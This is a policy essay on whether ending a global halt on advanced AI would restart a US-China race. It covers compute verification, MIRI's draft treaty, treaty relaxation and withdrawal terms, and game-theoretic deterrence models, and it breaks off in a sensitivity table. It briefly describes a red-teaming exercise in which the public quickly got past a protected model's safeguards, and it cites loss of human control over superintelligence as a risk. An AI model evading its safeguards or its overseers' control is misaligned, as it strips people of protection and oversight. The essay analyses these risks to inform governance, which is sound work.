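# Would returning control of AI to sovereign states after a halt restart the race?

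## What a halt would suspend, and what returning authority to states means

A halt on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding stop or cap on the development of AI beyond a set level, whether states agree on it or somebody imposes it on them. Its advocates mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. They usually intend the halt to end eventually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes a global moratorium that lasts until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. Returning authority to states means that, once the halt ends, national governments would again decide whether and how anyone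 may develop advanced AI on their territory.

One answer is that it would, because a halt stops the work without removing the motive to race. Governments would still distrust each other when the halt ended, and none could be sure what the others had done during it. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir argued in 2026 that such distrust already defeats a pause before it begins, since each state must slow down without knowing whether its rival has done so. Governments might well be in a worse position after a halt than before it, because compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) and know-how can accumulate during a pause. This overhang would bring a decisive lead closer and leave rivals less time to react.

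The opposite answer is that only states can keep AI restrained for long. Every data centre is on some state's territory and subject to its laws. A government can license it, inspect it, cut off its electricity and jail the people who run it. A body above the states would need either their cooperation, in which case they would still hold the power, or enough force to act without it, and few people would want to live under a body that powerful. Self-interest can also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium becomes each state's own best policy once it judges that losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough.

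States might be the only bodies able to sustain a halt and also the ones most tempted to break it.

As of December 2026 there is no global halt, and neither the United States nor China has stopped any AI development, so the evidence consists of drafts, models and analogies with older technologies. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, called for the two countries to slow development together. Donald Trump said that the only guardrail his country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate fear-mongering (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed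 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Race dynamics and the difficulty of checking

Race dynamics are the pressure on each rival to develop faster and less safely than it would otherwise choose, because it fears that the others will get ahead. If the United States stops training more powerful systems and China does not, China will lead in a technology that both governments connect with military and economic power. If China stops too, the United States could break its promise and take the lead by continuing in secret, and China knows this. Each government therefore has a reason to continue whatever it expects the other to do, even if both believe that the race may end in disaster.

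Roussel and colleagues distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the first, which they call preemption, each state fears its rival's first-mover advantage more than it fears catastrophe, so both race. In the second, a trust problem, each would rather pause as long as the other does, and races only because the other might cheat. Good inspection can settle a trust problem by removing the doubt, but under preemption it only lets each state learn sooner that the other is racing. In their model, preemption dominates when the two states are close to parity. This complicates ending a halt, because a long stop at a common cap gives the laggard time to catch up.

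*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the pressure to race as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another. A racing state risks defeat by its rival, a war triggered by fear of a shift in power, and the loss of human control over AI altogether. The paper also observes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so some of the present pressure may come from what Americans expect China to do.

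Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping to an agreement, would relieve much of this fear if it worked as well for AI as for missiles. A missile silo stays where it is and satellites can photograph it. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so inspectors have to look for the compute instead. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how small a site can get before searchers can no longer find it, measuring size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work). A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the installation fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000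 chips if the owner is trying to hide them.

How alarming this is depends on where the cap is set. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 computing operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site of 1,000 chips would reach the lower limit in about a month and the higher one in about eighty years. A high cap is therefore much easier to police than a low one. But a high cap does not stay safe, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so it has to be lowered as they improve.

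New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist, public data link 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after more searching.

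A trained model is harder to eliminate than a missile because it is a file, and anyone who keeps a copy keeps the capability. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is shut down, but they can hardly confirm that nobody took a copy of the model. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among the difficulties for inspectors looking for undeclared sites. Verification is not hopeless, and in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, think it could widen the scope for cooperation between the United States and China. But a government that regains its authority will still have to act on incomplete knowledge of its rivals.

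### The objection that there is no race

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. States keep accumulating capabilities, and no lead lasts long. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach, partly because o1 had shown that it worked. Knowledge also spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved over 16 million exchanges. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling its research, which would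 mean war.

They add that talk of a race helps to create one. Each side sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and invests in turn.

If Arbel and Tokson are right, returning authority to states is less dangerous than it seems. A state that resumed forbidden work would gain only a modest, temporary lead, and its rivals could wait for proof before reacting. Their view is also compatible with a halt, since they include measured pacing of frontier development and international agreements on military AI among the policies people could consider once they drop the race metaphor. But a halt is harder to enforce if competitors can copy an advance within months, because it then has to restrain many states besides the leaders.

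Arbel and Tokson's argument also has less force after a halt than it does now. If Washington and Beijing both think there is a finish line, they will run for it whether or not it exists, and a halt alone would not change their minds. Superintelligence is the harder problem for the argument. They grant that the first country to have it might gain enormous strategic advantages, and answer that building it before anyone can reliably align it with human goals would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but it does not show that there would be nothing to win. They doubt that self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a lasting one, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Five months later, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of such self-improvement were arguably visible in the work that coding agents already do for AI developers.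 A halt would exist to stop development short of superintelligence, where the claim that leads are brief is least secure.

### Agreed and imposed halts

What "return" means depends on how the halt began. In an agreed halt, states keep their authority but promise not to use part of it, just as a government that signs an arms treaty keeps its army. The moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is of this kind, as is the treaty that MIRI researchers drafted later in 2025. Returning authority then means that the promise ends because a fixed date arrives, the parties judge that AI research has met a stated test, or one of them withdraws.

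The same MIRI agenda describes a very different course, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establishes unilateral control over its development worldwide. This would impose a halt on every other country. Those countries would regain authority over AI only if the US government gave it up.

A group other than a government could also impose a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2022 that the first group to build a powerful AI it could control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He gave burning all GPUs as an example to show roughly how much power such an act would take, and said he did not recommend it. In his view, an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everybody else, and voluntary restraint among the leading powers would only delay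 the danger while chips spread and algorithms improve.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agreed that no weak act would be enough, but objected to planning a strong one. A laboratory that planned to burn the world's GPUs would frighten other laboratories into trying to carry out their own version first, so the plan would feed race dynamics long before anyone carried it out. The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate property law and national borders, and its own chief executive would have reason to fear them. Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this too would require somebody to monitor every computer in the world and use violence against countries that refused. He thought it sounded less frightening because Critch had left those parts vague.

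Yudkowsky's answer also applies to treaties. If the United States and China agreed to stop and then forced all other states to do the same, ending the halt would release the two from their agreement and restore authority that the others had never consented to give up.

Critch wrote about the fear that comes before a pivotal act, but that fear would probably continue afterward. Governments that had lost control of AI to a single actor would want to prevent that from happening again, and building the most powerful system first would look like the surest way. An agreed halt that worked would leave inspectors, records and some experience of parties keeping their promises, while an imposed halt would leave none of these unless the actor in control had put them in place before returning authority to states.

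### Forms of control, and the powers that make up authority

Once authority returns, control can take three forms. Under full reversion, no state is bound by agreed limits. Under national control with inspection, each state runs its own AI programme within agreed limits, and others can check that it complies. Under joint control, states act through one shared body that owns or directs the dangerous activity, for example by running the only data centres that may train frontier systems.

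The fear of a renewed race applies most plainly to full reversion, where only the rivals' own caution restrains them. National control under inspection keeps the limits but makes the inspectors' job harder than it was during the halt. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for declared sites, inspectors can power the chips off where monitoring leaves doubt, and check that they stay off. After a return, states have a right to run their chips, so inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden work on machines that are in constant use. Joint control ends rival programmes, at least officially, but states would then compete within the shared body over votes, staff and where the machines are located.

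"Authority" is too broad a word for comparing these arrangements because it covers four powers that different bodies can hold: authorising the rules, inspecting, punishing violations and deciding when development restarts. For instance, an international agency might inspect while only governments could punish. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide agreements into the rules, an institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance, but they have no separate category for the restart. States have good reason to fight over the power to decide the restart above all, since whoever holds it can keep a rival waiting or give itself a head start.

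For any halt, past or proposed, it matters who holds each of these powers, whether the rivalry persists when control changes hands, and how quickly a state could cheat. A breakout is a state's move, secret or open, to resume the restricted activity before others can respond. The response window is the time others have to detect a breakout and act before it gives that state a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint protects a country from a rival's secret advance only if the country can act in time.

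Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme needs eighteen months to gain a decisive advantage, and that rivals need six months to notice it and six more to decide and act. The rivals have six months to spare and little reason to race as a precaution. If an overhang cuts the eighteen months to nine, rivals who respond just as quickly will be three months too late. Every state can work this out in advance, so each has a reason to start first.

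## A draft treaty for a halt and the terms on which it would end

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at MIRI, wrote a complete draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles with commentary and is meant as an example for governments to adapt. They call many of their numbers guesses and accept that the political will to sign does not exist yet. In their plan, the United States and China start the agreement and then bring in other countries by offering access to chips and, if that fails, by imposing sanctions. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States halted, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries halted without global enforcement.

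### What the agreement would stop

The main limit is on training, and Scher and colleagues measure it in total computing operations because nobody can tell how capable a model will be before training it. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations. Developers would need permission and supervision for training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not below 10^22. A tighter limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already public, and governments cannot recall them.

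Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10^24 limit low to leave a margin of safety against better algorithms. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit.

Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a group of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a group that small could do little harm. Owners would keep their chips and go on running existing models while inspectors monitored them in person, by camera and through the site's power use. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips to hinder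 training, which needs far more data to pass between chips than running a finished model does. Chips that inspectors could not check would have to stay off. They would track new chips from the factory, and the United States and China could together cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

Secret sites are the treaty's weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 chips, which would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in one to three days, depending on how efficiently it ran.

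The agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a limit on computing alone would soon stop limiting capability. They would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. National agencies would punish offenders, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers anywhere in the coalition. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes enforcement more feasible. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice.

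They also assume that the halt begins before AI can do much AI research itself. Once it can, they write, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive inspections than they propose. If Rendall and colleagues are right that AI has arguably begun to automate this research, the draft already needs these controls and inspections.

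### Who would hold the four powers

The agreement creates a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections and propose changes to the rules, including the training limits. An Executive Council, which consists at first of the United States and China, must authorise the rules, and any new decision needs the consent of both countries. The Technical Body's director can change a training limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries can only make suggestions. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site.

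States and the Technical Body share the power to inspect. The body coordinates inspections and passes everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own checks with their intelligence services. If the Council calls for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the government concerned must open the site within 24 hours. But the Council can only call for one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to learn what the other was doing outside its declared sites.

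States keep the power to punish violations. The Council can call for sanctions once it finds a violation, though here too an accused member could block the finding. The draft therefore relies on what it calls protective actions. Any party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It does not need the Council's approval, although the Council reviews the action later. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power might find that promise hard to keep if its own data centres were bombed.

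The Council also decides when development restarts. The agreement has no end date, so either member can keep the halt going indefinitely by refusing to relax it, unless the other leaves.

MIRI's earlier version gave more power to an international body. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a central agency with a fifteen-member council. A majority could order an inspection or change the training limits even if China and the United States both objected. Amending the treaty itself required every party's acceptance. The later draft gives each of the two powers a veto, which makes the treaty easier for them to accept but also makes it harder to inspect them.

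Every country that joined, except the United States and China, would hand its authority over advanced AI to those two. They would keep their own authority but could only use it together. Most governments would therefore have more to regain at the end of the halt than the United States and China, the two most likely to race.

### What would count as a reason to stop

None of the fifteen articles contains a relaxation condition, a test that states must meet before loosening or ending a restriction. Scher and colleagues suggest some in the accompanying report but leave the details open. Researchers would need to agree that they have methods for aligning superintelligence with human goals, and they would need to have spent years solving such problems. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. There would also have to be a globally monitored project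 to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

For the last of the three main conditions, Scher and colleagues describe a single project, whereas if every government regained its freedom there would be an American programme, a Chinese one and perhaps several others. In principle one country could run the project while the rest watched, but neither the United States nor China would let the other run the only programme allowed to approach superintelligence, so they would have to control it jointly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper about how such agreements should end, also takes the condition to mean a unified project and assumes that everyone outside it would stay under the original limits. On this plan the halt would end for the shared project and continue for national programmes. States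 would regain separate authority only if the Council dropped the condition or the agreement collapsed.

Earlier treaties offer little help in writing such conditions. Finke examined nine agreements, on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none states what would fulfil its purpose and so end it. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the purpose is achieved. This omission does no harm in a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become unnecessary. But advocates of an AI halt would be asking governments to give up valuable technology temporarily without telling them what would bring it back.

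Finke proposes four criteria for judging a condition for relaxing the halt, ranked in this order: accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real danger, even when companies try to meet it on paper and opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. It preserves sovereignty if each state keeps a plausible way out in case its view of the risks changes. It is verifiable if all parties can tell that it has been met, and it has precedent if something similar has worked in earlier agreements. Finke bases the ranking on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it.

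These are the grades that Finke gives to seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
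| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy. It includes MIRI's test of agreement among researchers, but deciding what to ask them is difficult. If governments appointed a council of experts to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction within 25 years, some governments would reject the answer because they cared more about unemployment or were more willing to take risks.

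A narrower test would be easier to apply but might miss the danger. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too early.

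The number of AI-related incidents would be a similarly weak test of MIRI's condition on misuse. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents deliberately, and few incidents with today's models would be weak evidence about stronger ones. Finke makes both points, so a medium grade for accuracy seems generous. A global project is easier to verify, because it either exists or does not. But it might become more powerful than any of its members, and a state whose participation was required could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

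Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led two years later to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose limits from the start because AI moves faster than ozone depletion.

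The two plans differ most in what happens if governments disagree. The halt continues under MIRI's agreement, because both powers must consent to relaxing it. Under Finke's plan, it lapses unless the parties agree to continue, so a state that wanted to race could refuse every condition and extension until the limits expired. The result would be full reversion on a date known years in advance. Finke warns that developers who expected a fixed time limit to expire would use the remaining time to prepare, but Finke's own recommendation runs the same risk.

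The overhang could be large. Finke's plan assumes a cap on computing and lets research continue. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after five years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today, and the first run above the cap would achieve more. Progress might slow if researchers could not test their ideas at full scale, but it would not stop. MIRI's research restrictions would reduce the overhang but make the agreement much more intrusive.

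On the other hand, governments might never sign an agreement that a rival could prolong forever. A five-year commitment is easier to accept, and after five years of inspections the parties might trust each other enough to renew it. I expect that MIRI's version would hold longer if it were signed, but that Finke's is more likely to be signed.

### Leaving before the end

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for leaving a treaty. A state may leave on the terms the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

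A state can also claim that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. It must normally give the others three months to object. If they do, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they find none within a year, any of them can request conciliation, which ends in a nonbinding report.

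Finke thinks the most likely fundamental change would be a country outside the agreement coming close to building more advanced AI than the members. A claim on that basis would probably fail, because governments negotiating a halt would certainly have foreseen the problem. If they want members to be able to leave for that reason, they should write it into the treaty.

MIRI's agreement lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms treaties. The state must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must send all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or destroy them under supervision. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still take protective action against it. The timing matters legally because the Vienna Convention releases a departing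 state from further obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, and MIRI's terms would make the state give up its equipment while it was still a member.

It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so. A government that thought its supreme interests were in danger would be giving up its data centres just when it most wanted them. The withdrawal article also does not suspend a Council member's veto while that member prepares to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

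Finke proposes that a state give four months' notice before leaving, without having to dismantle anything. The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes twelve months, but the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a site for them, a member that gave notice when building began would be free to train larger models by the time the site could open, and could stay ahead. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

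This calculation covers only the threat from an outsider, not how much warning members need when one of them leaves. Members worried about an outsider want a short notice period, but those worried about another member want a long one. The calculation also assumes that the cap is near the scale of current frontier training. Under MIRI's much lower cap, an outsider could exceed the limit with a far smaller site, which it could probably build faster.

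Suppose the United States gives notice on 1 January under Finke's terms, and that it and China each have a monitored data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The United States must respect the cap until 1 May, but before then it can hire researchers, collect data and write the software for a much larger training run. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, as Scher and colleagues assume, the American data centre could complete 10^24 operations within three hours of the cap ending and 10^27 by late August.

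China learns of the plan on 1 January. If it gives notice that day, it will also be free on 1 May. If its leaders first spend six weeks trying to change Washington's mind, it will be free in mid-June and start six weeks behind. It is safer to give notice immediately and negotiate afterwards, especially since the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect. Other countries would reason the same way. A country with no large data centre would be worse off, because even if it started building on 1 January, it would be ready by May only if it matched the fastest construction on record.

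If the United States decided to withdraw under MIRI's terms, China would have a year to respond and could check whether American chips were leaving the country. If none had left after six months, China would still have six months to organise sanctions or prepare an attack. It would also have less reason to withdraw as well, because it would have to give up its own chips. But these terms would work only if the departing state obeyed the dismantling rule or the others were willing to enforce it. If both powers ignored the rule, they would have a year to prepare for a race.

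There is still a good argument for an exit clause. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a right to leave works as insurance. States join more readily if they know they can leave when circumstances change or other members withdraw, and a long notice period discourages them from leaving suddenly to take advantage of the rest. Finke adds that a state with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.

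Past treaties give this argument some support. Finke found that no country had used the exit clauses in the biological weapons and ozone treaties, and that only North Korea had used the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea first gave notice in 1993 but reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It left for good in 2003. The United States has used the Paris climate agreement's exit clause twice.

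But a country that leaves the Paris Agreement does not threaten to overtake the others within months. In an AI halt, one state's departure would be the strongest reason for the next to leave, and the right to withdraw that persuades states to join would also let them all leave together. A notice period of four months, with every data centre intact, gives rivals a date by which to prepare to race. A right to withdraw is therefore safest when the notice period is longer than the other states need to respond and the departing state cannot keep the equipment for a quick start.

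## A model of how long two paused rivals can trust each other

A notice period helps only when a state announces that it is leaving, so if one cheats in secret, the others have only the response window. Researchers have used mathematical models to study when rivals in that position would keep to an agreement, and a recent model gives a date for when they would stop.

### What rivals know about each other

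*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work builds on. It began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

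A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that μ is 2, enmity (e) is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Two teams take full precautions, so there is no disaster. Five teams choose a level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

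Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster goes from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. In the last case, the stronger team's precautions depend only on its lead. It can be careful and still win if it is far ahead, but it takes no precautions if the teams are level.

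These results count against returning authority to states. Doing so would put several national programmes back in the race, and inspectors would tell each state how close the others were.

But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states in a race where luck also matters. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains so little that both states take full precautions, whatever they know about each other. As small leads become more decisive, secrecy is at first more dangerous than openness. Openness becomes more dangerous only when a small lead nearly decides the race. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish their results and still invest in safety, which Armstrong's model would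 not predict.

Inspection therefore does not necessarily make a race worse. But in both models, states choose their precautions only once, and neither model covers agreeing to stop, cheating on that agreement or getting caught.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leading state and a follower that keep their own AI programmes but agree to stop improving their systems for 36 months. Safety research continues, and either state can cheat by secretly resuming development.

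Several of the numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in about a week. The group estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

A halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests because the follower has been learning from it. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means acquiring what the leader already knows. If the follower's own research proceeds at a steady speed, the time it needs to catch up is

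T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

where T* is the catch-up time in months, G is the gap in capability when the leader halts, a is the speed of the follower's own research, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader is six units ahead and both states have been advancing by one unit a month, so the lead is six months. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. After the leader stops, the follower still gains one unit in the first month or so. Once it has closed half the gap, there is half as much left to copy, so it gains 0.6 units a month, and near the end it gains little more than 0.2. It takes about twelve months to close the whole gap.

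Gan's full calibration also lets research speed up as compute and AI systems improve. In that calibration, a follower that starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured this share; Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's estimates. In the simpler formula above, a twelve-month catch-up time implies a share of 58 per cent if the lead is eight months and 94 per cent if it is four.

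### The price of deterrence

The next step is to ask whether either state would want to cheat. Gan assigns these payoffs to each country:

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to this country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one of them advances, and then that country gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping 3 (survival plus half the control), so its expected payoff is 2.5 after subtracting 0.2. A country that breaks out successfully has an 80 per cent chance of keeping all 5, so its expected payoff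 is 3.2 after subtracting 0.8.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). So both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 2.5.

Now suppose that monitoring would reveal a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is exp(−mw). If the other country does detect the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with the 1.0 of a race. Cheating is therefore worth

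3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × [1 − exp(−mw)]

and complying is worth 2.5. For cheating to be no better than complying, exp(−mw) must be at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 0.68. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ 0.383, so the monitoring needed for deterrence is at least 0.383/w. Halving the window doubles it.

With a window of twelve months, this comes to 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because a successful cheat gains 0.7 compared with complying and an unsuccessful one loses 1.5.

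Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Preventing cheating takes 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the response window in months. To stay within the limit, w must be at least 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than each country gains by cooperating.

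At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed if anyone attempted them. Real governments might want far better odds. To stop nine out of ten within a twelve-month window, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### How compute growth shortens the window

At the start of the pause the follower needs twelve months to catch up, comfortably more than 6.89. But the pause does not stop either country from installing more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A follower that cheats two years into the pause starts from the same capability as it had on the first day, but with far more chips, so it reaches the leader sooner:

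| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so cooperation is barely worthwhile at month 18 and no longer worthwhile at month 24. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the two countries cannot sustain the agreement after then. More monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would pay for it. The agreement becomes unsustainable even though both countries keep their promises and the gap in capability stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the change.

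The overhang here is the idle compute, which grows throughout the pause. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, has a five-year pause, more than three times 18.9 months.

### What moves the date

Gan reruns the calculation with different assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
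| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
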